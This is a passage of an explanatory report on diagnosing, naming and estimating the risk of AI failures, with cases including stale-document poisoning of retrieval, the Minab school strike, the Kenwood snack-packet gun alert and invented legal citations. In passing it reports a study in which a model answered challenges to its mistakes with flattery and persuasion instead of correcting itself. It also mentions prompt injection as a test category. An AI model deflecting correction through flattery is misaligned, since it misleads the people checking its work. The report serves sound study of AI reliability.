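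Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often such a document turns a model's correct answer into a wrong one. They collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and online platform rules in which official guidance had reversed. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine under which judges deferred to federal agencies. The researchers first asked a model about the current position without any document. If it answered correctly, they asked again with a document supporting the old position.

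When the prompt included the outdated document under a heading that gave its year, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Many operators write this kind of instruction to prevent hallucination. GPT-5.5, a more capable model, lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers after it received a single outdated document.

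The same models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they could generally use what they received, but they were bad at telling whether it still applied. Printing dates on the documents helped little. In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document and moved only the date of the question, from before the reversal to after it. The answers changed only modestly. Once the prompt stated explicitly when the guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The smaller models improved less.

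For the pumps, this means "manifest dated 12 January" is a poor safeguard. "Buyer's name invalid since 3 March, when the waterworks bought the goods" is much better, but somebody has to notice the sale and write the note.

Search software does not reliably rank a newer record above an older one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days". The two versions differ by one number, so the software rates them as almost equally close to any question about the policy. The paper cites an earlier system that tracks document versions. That system correctly answered 90% of questions about changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

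Sorting partly by date helps a little. When Ahmed and colleagues re-ranked the retrieved documents by both relevance and recency, the share of overturned answers fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit shrank when dates were missing, and wrong dates could put the outdated document first. Cargo papers with unreliable descriptions may well have unreliable dates too.

A stricter approach takes old facts out of use. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes a product that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "crates, buyer, city waterworks". When a newer entry gives a different value, a fixed rule retires the old one. In Yadav's four tests on changing knowledge, the product's accuracy was 0.95 to 1.00, compared with 0.20 to 0.47 for ordinary retrieval. However, Yadav's company sells the product, and the tests covered subjects such as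 code and software settings, where the latest entry is normally right. On a ship, the latest entry could be a smuggler's forgery, and the rule would then retire the correct entry.

### Classifiers

A classifier that flags the pumps as weapons parts needs a different kind of repair. Engineers can start by checking the scores of the items it wrongly flagged. Suppose inspectors have opened the crates behind the last 200 flags. If harmless pumps score between 0.80 and 0.85 and real weapons parts score above 0.90, a threshold of 0.88 would have removed those false alarms without missing any weapons parts in that sample. If the pumps score 0.95, higher than many of the real parts, no threshold can separate them. The engineers then have to retrain the classifier with correctly labelled pump lines or give it more information, such as the buyer's name.

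A version of the rewording check can guide the retraining. If "industrial pumps" scores 0.83 and "water pumps for industrial use" scores 0.20, the classifier is reacting to particular words, and the new training examples should vary those words.

Sometimes the classifier was accurate when its builders tested it, but the cargo has since changed. A company might start shipping a new type of pump that resembles none of the training examples. Researchers call this distribution shift. Yang and colleagues cover it in a separate chapter of their survey from hallucination and uncertainty. The remedies they list include detecting inputs unlike the training data, which the operator could then send to a person, and further training on the new material. Someone who called the false flag a hallucination and searched for advice on that would probably find little about either remedy.

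### Misreadings

If the model received the right passage and its output still conflicts with it, a person or software has to compare the two line by line. The operator can require the system to quote the exact manifest line behind each claim, and software can then confirm that the quotation appears in the document. This check catches invented lines but not real lines that fail to support the claim, so a person or a second model must also judge whether "industrial pumps" justifies "weapons parts".

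Two results from 2025 support putting the effort here. In *FAIR-RAG*, nearly a third of the errors arose after the system had retrieved the correct evidence, so better search would not have prevented them. Ackermann and Emanuilov's Licensing Oracle shows that automatic checking can work, but it needs a complete and correct reference, which a ship's papers rarely provide.

When a paper is scanned, the model may misread what is on the page rather than reason badly about it. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because many systems let an operator pay for more reasoning, where the model writes out more intermediate steps before it answers. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with text and symbols. For example, one question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have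 no steam rising from them, and a model that has miscounted the mugs can reason at length from the wrong number.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the perception errors included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). A system that reads a goods code from the row above is making roughly the first kind of error, misjudging a position. The 73% partly reflects the make-up of the exam, in which 316 of the 544 questions included an image. But *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern in 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles, attributing 53% to perception and just 5% to abstract reasoning. The other 41% or so involved things the picture did not show directly, such as a quantity hidden behind an obstacle.

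None of these pictures was a shipping document, and reading a printed table is a different skill from counting mugs. Still, if a system has misread a scan, it makes more sense to run the scan through a second extraction tool and compare the results, or to have a person read the original image, than to start by raising the reasoning setting. If the two extractions put the goods code in different rows, the operator has found the fault without involving the language model.

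### Missing knowledge

If no passage contains the answer and every wording fails, the operator can supply the information or let the system abstain. External knowledge corrected only about 20% of confabulations in the tests by Kim and colleagues, whereas the models in Ahmed and colleagues' study nearly always followed an up-to-date document. The results probably differ because Ahmed and colleagues supplied a document that contained the answer, while the methods in the other study had to provide useful knowledge themselves.

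Before anyone builds a retrieval system, an investigator can test whether missing knowledge caused the error by pasting the right document into the prompt. If the answer is now correct, retrieval is worth building, as long as the search can find that document. If the answer is still wrong, the problem is not missing knowledge.

Some answers are not in any document the system could reach. If the manifest omits the pumps' end use and nobody has recorded it elsewhere, a larger archive gives the model more loosely related material to guess from. The right output is then "end use not stated". Explicitly inviting the model to abstain makes that output more likely, as does the safeguard Kalai and colleagues tried, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

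*When Old Facts Return* (2026), a study of outdated answers, points out that a system can lower its error rate by refusing more often while becoming less useful. If wrong answers fall from 20 in 100 to 5 after a repair, the operator should check whether the other 15 became right answers or refusals, and whether the system now also refuses questions it used to answer correctly.

### Rewritten text

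If a rewrite turned "may be suitable for a weapons programme" into "parts for a weapons programme", the rewriting step needs repair, not the model that answered the question. Belem and colleagues found that telling the rewriting model to preserve the level of certainty prevents only some of these changes.

The operator can also mark which sentences an AI system wrote or rewrote and attach the original wording. The next reader can then see that a sentence may have passed through a model and check the earlier version, though the mark itself doesn't correct any errors. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials didn't discover that a chatbot had helped produce the report until the operation was already under way. If an earlier reader had known, they could have asked for the chatbot's first answer.

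The case for such marks rests more on reasoning than on measurement, and a badly designed mark could be useless. If every report ends with the same line, "AI tools may have assisted in preparing this product", readers will soon ignore it. A note beside the sentence about weapons parts, linked to the original wording "may be suitable", gives a reader in a hurry something specific to check.

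## Naming the failure in a news or incident report

Reporters and safety officers usually have to describe a failure before anyone has run the checks in the previous section. For the Chinese ship, they used terms ranging from "AI mistake" to "hallucination" without knowing the cause. Each of the better-documented failures calls for different words. These include a missile strike that relied on outdated data, a gun alert triggered by a snack packet, and court filings that cite nonexistent cases.

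### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard base beside it. According to Just Security, a journal on law and security, it became separate from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, with its own fence, three public entrances and a sports field.

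Published death tolls range from 157 to 182. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Airwars, a London conflict-tracking group, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the total at no more than 168. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, gives Iranian state media's count as 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in all. Other accounts give 168 as the total, so a writer who repeats that number needs to check whom it covers.

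People suspected AI early on. On 6 March, the local news site This Week in Worcester ran the headline *AI Error May Have Contributed to Girl's School Bombing in Iran*. AI Productivity's *Pentagon Investigates Whether AI Targeting Error Led to Iran School Bombing* summarises the allegation that an AI program had flagged the school's position from old archived intelligence. A commenter on the forum Hacker News pointed out that the story had no named sources. Altfield's blog post *The Banality of AI* raised the possibility that the school was picked because of a hallucination. The post also refers to "false-positive hallucinations", which conflates two terms with different meanings.

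*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a letter of 12 March in which more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used AI to identify the school as a target, without asserting that it had. They named the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, drone feeds and other intelligence. According to the version of the article in Air Force Times, Maven includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which helps to rank targets.

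Two opposite answers appeared on 18 March. One was *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor carries a notice that its contents are not the OECD's official views. The entry's summary names "a US military AI system, reportedly Claude" as the cause and puts the deaths at 165–180. Yet the entry classifies the event as a hazard, meaning a harm that could happen, because "no direct harm or incident has occurred". The same explanation appears word for word under an Italian article about Anthropic's court case against the Pentagon, which the monitor had grouped with the strike. A count of incidents based on this classification would leave out the deaths at the school.

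Albergotti (2026) gave the other answer in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by Semafor. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed human analysts. They said people had missed changes in satellite images, and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. Albergotti wrote that the compound had probably been on a list of targets that the US compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

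Later reporting supports the explanation about old records. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, which found that an intelligence analyst had flagged the changes at the site in 2019. The analyst used a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as part of the base, and officers at US Central Command reportedly set the strike's coordinates without checking that label against current images.

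"Outdated data" is therefore the best short description, but it leaves out a decision that Cohen's sources described. They said senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If the sources are right, the commanders had reason to doubt the data before the strike.

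"Humans, not AI" also goes beyond the evidence. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. Nobody has publicly established whether Maven ranked the school from the old record. If it did, its output was an input error, and both the AI system and the people who maintained the record played a part. Albergotti argued that AI would be unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people can. That may be true of a system asked to look for changes at a site, but the language models Ahmed and colleagues tested often followed an outdated document even when they had known the right answer.

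Some journalists described the strike without going beyond what they knew. A CNN story from March, which the broadcaster KSL carried as *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, named the actor, the event and the probable cause, and its full headline added "sources say". The Associated Press published its long reconstruction in July without mentioning AI. At that point the Pentagon had not released its findings, and President Trump was still telling reporters, "I don't think it was us."

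Official labels can be even less informative than "AI error". According to Lawfare, a site on national security law, the United States called a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility a "tragic incident" and a 2021 strike that killed ten Afghan civilians a "tragic mistake". Both phrases express regret without giving a cause.

### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a student named Taki Allen was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. An AI system from Omnilert, which analyses footage from the district's security cameras, flagged the packet as a possible gun. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that several police officers arrived minutes later, pointed their guns, handcuffed and searched him, and found the packet.

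The incident involved two failures. The detector misclassified a snack packet as a gun, and then people acted on an alert that their colleagues had already cancelled. According to a Particle News timeline drawn from district records, the system raised the alert at 7:04 p.m., safety staff cancelled it by 7:06, the principal reported it at 7:17, and the police arrived at about 7:23. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun* reports that the principal did not know about the cancellation.

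In a statement to the Baltimore Sun (2025), Omnilert used the technical term "false positive" for the alert but said that the system had responded as designed. Its spokesperson told reporters that the lighting, the colouring of the packet and the way Allen held it had caused the misidentification. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because the company declined to release the image.

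Education Week's *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos* (2025), an essay critical of AI security in schools, objects to Omnilert's claim that its system "functioned as intended". The claim is defensible in one sense, because a detector that sends doubtful images to a person will produce some false positives, and the reviewers rejected this one within two minutes. But the claim is only about the system's design. What matters to a student is whether there was a gun, and by that standard the alert was wrong. A reporter who quotes the company can include both facts in one sentence: "Omnilert said the system worked as designed when it flagged a snack packet as a possible gun."

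The press mostly used everyday words that suit a classifier. The Baltimore Banner and the CNN report carried by ABC 17 News called it a "false alarm", and Stevens in the AFRO newspaper wrote that the system had "misidentified" the packet. East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun* reported that the system had "mistakenly determined" that the packet was a gun. "Hallucination" would have been a poor choice, because the detector reacted to a real object.

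A report that describes only the detector's failure does not explain why the police came. County councilman Julian Jones told The Baltimore Banner that serious events tend to have "multiple failure points". The school district responded by retraining its staff and clarifying whom they should contact after hours. Those steps address the failure to pass on the cancellation but would not stop the detector from flagging another packet.

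### Citations to cases that do not exist

The term "hallucination" applies most clearly to invented court cases. A person asks a chatbot for legal support, the chatbot produces the name, court and date of a decision that no court issued, and the person cites it in a filing. Anyone with access to court records can confirm that the decision does not exist, so it is much easier to disprove than a claim about a ship's cargo.

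Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about such filings. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) found 149 cases there in June 2025 and 690 that December. According to Vaquill, a company that blogs about legal AI, the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States. It therefore grew by about three cases a day between June and December 2025 and by about five a day over the next ten months.

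These numbers count decisions, not invented citations, and cannot be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, with some exceptions where someone alleged the use of AI but nobody confirmed it. False citations that nobody noticed are therefore left out. Some of the growth may reflect better detection, although eDiscovery Today doubts this because researchers have not found a matching number of older cases.

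A search of court records can show that a case is fictitious, but not that a chatbot invented it, because a person can also make up a citation or garble a real one. To call the citation a hallucination, a reporter needs an admission, a court's finding or the chat log. Without any of these, the reporter can accurately write "a citation to a case that does not exist."

The Decoder's headline *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* avoids the word "hallucination". The reader learns who acted, what they submitted and where it came from. Its one weakness is the word "Lawyers", because Charlotin's rules refer to any "party", and some parties represent themselves.

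### How writers use the word

Writers use "hallucination" so loosely that it often means little more than "false". *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of published definitions, includes one from a legal setting that covers "inaccurate or unusual outputs" from a system that cannot interpret data correctly, and one from robotics that covers any unpredictable output from a language model.

Some researchers apply the word "hallucination" even to articles that they believe people wrote. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a check of 100 news articles that detection software had labelled as AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled as human-written. At least one "hallucinated claim" appeared in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. The errors included fabricated quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. Using one word for both groups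 simplifies the comparison, but a journalist's wrong date is ordinarily just a mistake. These figures don't show how often newspapers use "hallucination" or what they mean by it.

Developers use both "hallucination" and plainer words such as "mistake." The paper by Kalai and other researchers at OpenAI has "hallucinate" in its title, while the company's public notice, quoted in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), begins "ChatGPT can make mistakes." Plain wording can also convey the danger of confident falsehoods, as in the Axios headline *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026).

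### Experiments on wording

No published experiment appears to have compared readers' reactions to the same false output under the labels "hallucination" and "error". Claims that "hallucination" makes people more forgiving, or more careful, are therefore guesses based on studies of related questions.

The nearest result comes from *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, which compared people's reactions to bias, hallucination and factual error. Across 325 ratings, the three kinds of failure did not differ significantly in how severe they seemed (p = .083), but they did differ significantly in whether people would trust the chatbot to be right the next time (p = .002). Here p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the kind of failure had no effect. Both effects were small. The test statistics imply that the kind of failure accounted for about 1.5%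 of the variation in severity and 3.8% of the variation in future trust. But participants judged different mistakes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the word from the effect of the mistake.

There is better evidence on the effects of describing an AI system as an actor rather than a tool. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* reports an experiment in which about 320 people read about the same art project, with AI described either as the artist's tool or as the artist. People who read that AI was the artist assigned it more responsibility. They also saw it as more human-like, by about 0.3 standard deviations assuming equal group sizes, which most researchers would call a small effect.

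Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested a situation closer to reading an incident report. Participants read about a "Dr. AI" that gave dangerous health advice, in a text that presented the AI as either an agent or an instrument. They then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were. As the title indicates, the framing affected these judgements. This is directly relevant to headlines such as Campbell's about the Chinese ship, which made AI the subject of the sentence.

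Effects on trust are less consistent. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) gave 954 people either human-like or plainly mechanical descriptions of invented AI products and asked which product they would trust. Overall, the human-like descriptions did not make people more likely to trust a product, and the type of product seemed to matter more. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), people who watched a video presenting language models as companions believed more strongly that the models had intentions and memories. A follow-up with 604 participants repeated that finding but found mixed effects on how much people relied on a model's factual answers.

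The seriousness of a failure can also affect people's reactions more than the description does. The University at Buffalo (2025) surveyed more than 300 working adults about workplace scenarios in which they relied on AI for decisions. Describing the AI as highly competent made people more forgiving of small mistakes, but after a major mistake, trust fell sharply regardless of the description. Readers of a report on the Minab strike are reacting to the deaths of children, so choosing "error" or "hallucination" probably would not change their view of the failure's severity much.

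These studies give a writer more reason to worry about the subject of the sentence than about the noun that names the failure. Researchers could test the noun too by reusing the "Dr. AI" design, keeping the advice and grammar the same, and changing only "this error" to "this hallucination".

### Does the word excuse anyone?

Critics argue that calling an AI's falsehood a "hallucination" excuses the people responsible too easily. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Sherwood, 2025), a message to an engineers' mailing list, passed on a book's complaint that the word suggests a mind inside the machine. Readers who accept that suggestion can easily treat the falsehood as something that happened to the machine, and overlook the company that chose to sell the system and the customer who chose not to check its output.

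The word can also shift blame from the maker to the user. Economist Writing Every Day's *Hallucination as a User Error* (2025) describes responses to a paper about invented citations. One reader objected that the researchers had tested only GPT-4o, which the reader considered too weak to use. The post suggests that people may come to blame a hallucination on the user for picking the wrong tool, as they would blame someone who tried to drill a hole with a screwdriver. Blaming the user is fair when a lawyer files citations without looking them up, but less fair when the user's employer supplied the chatbot and gave no warning.

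Defenders of the word "hallucination" reply that it warns people that a chatbot may invent things, which "error" does not. A lawyer warned only about errors may check a citation's page numbers without checking that the case exists. Some users need this warning. In the survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 31% of participants reported a significant loss of trust because of hallucinations, 20% a minor loss and 49% no change. Some of those who lost the most trust had apparently never heard of the problem until the survey showed them an example. One wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me" now made them feel insecure.

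But it was an example that changed their minds, and a good report can give one without using the word. The warning may also be too narrow. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested AI tools on a journalist's task, answering questions from a set of documents. It found hallucinations in 13% of responses from Google's NotebookLM and 40% of those from ChatGPT and Gemini. The models had added confident analysis that the documents did not support, and turned opinions the documents attributed to someone into statements of fact. They had not made up people or misstated numbers. A reader who takes "hallucination" to mean a made-up name could check every name in such an answer and still miss the problem.

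AI systems other than language models can also be confidently wrong. Livingstone recounts a 2021 US Air Force test in which an experimental targeting system was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. The general who described the test called the system "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. A report can use that phrase to warn readers clearly about an object-recognition system without implying that it invented anything.

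The critics are right that "the AI hallucinated" excuses the user, but "the AI made an error" does so just as much. The solution is to name the people in the same sentence as the system. For example, "A lawyer filed six cases that a chatbot had invented" warns readers that chatbots can invent things and makes clear who filed the cases.

### A wording procedure

A writer can avoid most of these problems by answering four questions before choosing a label:

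1. What was false, and by what standard?
2. Which system produced the false output? "AI" is too vague if the answer could be a chatbot, a camera system or an old database.
3. Who relied on it, and what did they do?
4. What does anyone know about the cause, and who is the source?

The word "hallucination" is justified if a generative model produced the statement and worded it as fact, and someone has checked the material the model received and found no support for the statement. If any of these conditions is not met, "false claim" or "false output" is safer. For the Chinese ship, the public evidence supports "a chatbot's false claim about the cargo" and nothing more specific.

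A chatbot's explanation of its own error is not reliable evidence of the cause. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged a model's mistakes, and it responded with persuasion, including flattery, instead of correcting itself. A reporter should check the chatbot's explanation like any other output and not print it as a finding.

The table shows how the answers differ for the three kinds of failure.

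| Question | Minab school | Kenwood High School | Invented court case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was false? | The target data listed a school as part of a naval base | The alert reported a possible gun, but the object was a snack packet | The filing cites a decision that no court issued |
| Which system? | A military target database. The role of AI is not publicly known | Omnilert's gun detector | A chatbot, if there is an admission, a log or a court's finding |
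| Who relied on it? | The officers who set the coordinates and the commanders who approved the strike | The principal, then the police | Whoever signed the filing |
| What do people know about the cause? | Sources describe an old record, a note that never reached the database, and warnings that commanders bypassed | The company points to lighting, colour and grip. The principal did not know about the cancellation | The case is missing from court records |
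| Suitable term | Outdated data | False positive | Hallucination, or invented citation |

An incident database should record these answers in separate fields, each with a date and a source, so that an investigator can change the suspected cause without rewriting the description of what happened. The OECD monitor's entry on Minab shows why this matters. Its headline presents an AI error as an established fact, and later readers cannot see how weak the evidence was.

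That headline, "AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran", includes a cause nobody has established and leaves out the military that fired the missile. A better version is "US strike killed at least 157 at Iranian school after officers used outdated target data, sources say". A line below it could add, "The Pentagon has not published what part, if any, AI played." In March, before Airwars had finished its count, the right number would have been "more than 150".

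Campus Safety's full headline, "Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School AI Security System", correctly identifies the object and the system. But a reader could think that the only harm was a silly alert and the only remedy is a better detector. A headline written using the procedure also includes the people: "Police handcuffed Maryland student over bag of chips after principal reported a cancelled AI gun alert".

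## Estimating the risk of a repeat

A failure may happen again even after it has a name and a suspected cause, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on preventing that. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD, treat risk much as NIST does, as a function of probability and severity. For false AI output, it helps to split the probability in two, since a false report usually does little damage until it gets past the people who might have stopped it:

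expected harm = n × f × p × H

- n is the number of items the system processes in a given period.
- f is the share of those items for which it produces a false output.
- p is the chance that a false output passes every check before someone acts on it.
- H is the average harm when someone does act on it.

The cause of an error affects f, because a system that reads tables badly will fail more often on tables, and it affects p, because some errors are easier to catch than others. It does not affect the harm, H. If a chatbot's error leads armed sailors to board the wrong ship, the crew will be just as frightened and the risk of a quarrel with China just as great whether the chatbot invented the cargo, misread a table or copied a false manifest.

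H depends instead on what people do with the output. Having a port inspector open a crate does far less harm than an armed boarding, so an operator can reduce H without knowing why the system failed. The average can also hide a rare catastrophe. If 999 mistaken boardings in 1,000 end with an apology and one starts a war, the war accounts for nearly all of the expected harm.

### Two suspicious cargoes in 20,000

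Suppose an AI system screens 20,000 manifests, two of which describe cargo of real concern. Averaged over many such batches, it flags 90% of the cargoes of concern and 0.5% of the harmless ones. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Of real concern | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.8 | 100 | 101.8 |
| Not flagged | 0.2 | 19,898 | 19,898.2 |
| Total | 2 | 19,998 | 20,000 |

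Only about 1.8% of flags are therefore correct (1.8 out of 101.8). Even a false positive rate of 0.5% produces about 100 false flags when almost 20,000 manifests are harmless. The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all examined items that have the property the system is meant to detect, which here is one in 10,000.

If the same system screened 2,000 manifests from ships already under suspicion, and one in ten was of real concern, it would produce 180 true flags and nine false ones, so about 95% of its flags would be correct. The base rate for ships like the Chinese one is unknown.

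Adding an independent check, such as a call to the buyer, that passes 95% of true flags and 5% of false ones would leave about 1.7 true flags and five false ones. A flag that passes would then be right about 25% of the time. That is a large improvement, but three out of four boardings based on these flags would still be mistakes. A second check of the same quality would raise the figure to about 87%, if it didn't fail on the same cases as the first.

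When the same model reformats the report, the chance that a flag is right stays at 1.8%, because the model receives no new evidence and passes every flag, true or false. The analyst's second use of AI in the cargo case was a step of this kind. The officials who re-examined the report did check it, but only after planes were in the air.

### Which checks catch which causes

The 5% in this example is an average, and few checks work equally well on every kind of error. Suppose 40 of the 100 false flags come from misreadings that appear only on some runs, 35 from errors the model makes nearly every time, and 25 from bad records, such as a manifest that names the wrong buyer. The table shows how many of each would remain after each of four possible steps. Every step except reformatting also loses 5% of the true flags.

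| Step | Inconsistent misreadings | Persistent errors | Bad records | False flags left | Chance that a remaining flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatting by the same model | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 | 1.8% |
| Asking the same question again | 12 | 33 | 25 | 70 | 2.4% |
| Using a different tool on the same papers | 4 | 7 | 25 | 36 | 4.5% |
| Calling the buyer or inspecting the cargo | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 25% |

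Asking the same tool again exposes many inconsistent misreadings but few persistent errors, which include what Kim and colleagues call confabulations. Asking a different tool catches more of both, although two models trained on similar text may share some mistakes. Neither method can expose a bad record, because every tool that reads the manifest gets the same wrong name. With 25 false flags from bad records, a check that relies on the papers alone could raise the chance that a flag is right to at most about 7%, even if it caught every misreading.

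Diagnosing the cause is worthwhile even though it doesn't change the harm. An operator who establishes that most false flags come from outdated buyer names can stop paying for a second AI model and spend the money on phone calls.

The cause also affects whether failures come singly or in groups. If they are independent and m of them get through in an average year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−m). With five a year, a repeat is almost certain. To bring the chance down to 10%, the operator would have to cut m to about 0.1, a fifty-fold reduction. Failures caused by bad records are not independent, because one wrong entry for a buyer can produce a false flag on every shipment that buyer receives. Correcting that entry then prevents many failures.

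To estimate f, an operator can run the system on cases with known answers. If it processes 600 harmless manifests without a false flag, the operator can be about 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.5%. But a rate just under that would still produce nearly 100 false flags in 20,000 manifests. The test manifests should also resemble the ones the system will process, because a sample without scanned tables, for example, cannot show how often the system misreads columns in them.

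### How often people catch the error

Many organisations rely on a person as the main check, so p depends on whether that person checks the output and which errors they notice. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites an EY survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content (27% in Germany). It also cites a KPMG and University of Melbourne study in which 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on AI too much.

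Even a good check does little if people usually skip it. If only 27% of the flags in the example received the independent check, about 74 of the 100 false flags would get through. The chance that a remaining flag was right would be about 2.3%, compared with 25% if every flag were checked. The surveys cover ordinary users, and people seem to verify more when they think the consequences matter, so intelligence analysts may well check more often. But the false cargo report still reached an operation in progress.

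People who check an AI system's answer may still miss errors, depending on what they check it against. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for verifying an AI system's answer about a document: the whole PDF, passages found by a keyword search, and an explanation written by a language model. People were faster with the passages or the explanation than with the PDF, and they remained confident with either. But the explanations led them to rely more on the answers, which made them worse at detecting wrong ones. The passages were a good compromise for simple questions, while the full document may support greater accuracy on complex ones.

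Like the reformatting step, a model's explanation can make a claim more convincing without adding evidence. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reviews several earlier studies in which explanations made people agree more with an AI system whether or not it was right. Some designers try to counter this by making users stop and think before they accept an answer. According to the same review, this reduces overreliance but doesn't make people better at choosing when to rely on the system. In the cargo example, for instance, a reviewer who rejected half of all flags at random would prevent 50 false alarms, but the remaining flags would still be right only 1.8% of the time. In the paper's own experiments, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones only when they were given outside information suited to the subject.

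Marking the uncertain parts of an answer to reduce misplaced confidence can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested marks on single tokens, on relations (how things named in the answer are connected) and on the answer as a whole. Token marks made people agree with the AI system more often. Relation marks led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, and participants reported relying more on the AI system and its uncertainty information. A mark on "weapons programme" could therefore have the opposite of its intended effect if the analyst relies on it instead of opening the manifest.

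This research doesn't easily yield a value of p, because the experiments measure different things. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier studies that measured the accuracy of car-buying decisions, the identification of medical conditions, and whether people choose a model's confident wrong answer over looking up the answer. An intelligence office would get a more useful number by planting errors in its own drafts and counting how many its reviewers miss.

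*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) offers a template for such a test. Participants completed three timed tasks with access to a chatbot and a search engine. The researchers inserted plausible falsehoods into the chatbot's answers and measured how much of this false information ended up in the participants' final work. The falsehoods represented hallucinations, outdated knowledge and prompt injection (hidden instructions that manipulate a model). An office that recorded its results separately for each of these would learn which kinds of error its reviewers tend to miss.

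Even a caught error can do harm if the correction doesn't reach the person about to act. At Kenwood High School, reviewers cancelled a false gun alert within two minutes, but the police still came. A test that stops when a reviewer marks an output as false would miss this kind of failure.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Organisations that record AI failures mostly classify them by consequence. NIST's guide comes closest to giving the label a formal role, because it matches its suggested actions to the risks it lists, including confabulation. Someone who files a failure under confabulation will find advice about verifying sources and citations, while filing it under "human-AI configuration", which covers over-reliance, leads to a different set of actions. The cargo report arguably belongs in both categories. The guide is voluntary, and neither category determines how severe a failure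 is.

Under the OECD definitions by Perset and Aranda, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. Either is "serious" if the actual or possible harm is grave enough, for example a death. The definitions don't mention hallucination.

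Under these definitions, the cargo report is a hazard, and probably a serious one because people can die in an armed boarding. But Perset and Aranda count financial losses as harm to property, so someone could argue that the cost of sending up planes for nothing makes the case an incident. The argument would be the same if the chatbot had copied a false manifest. The Minab strike is a serious incident if an AI system contributed to it, even by processing an old record correctly, and falls outside the scheme if none did.

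The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, uses "incident" more broadly than the OECD does. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. A near miss is therefore an incident in this database but a hazard under the OECD's definitions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also includes near misses among incidents, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

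An error does not qualify for the database just because someone calls it a hallucination. Under the guide, an invented citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft is normally a product error, but the same citation in a court filing is an incident. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody relies on is usually an "issue", the database's term for a hazard or concern without a qualifying event.

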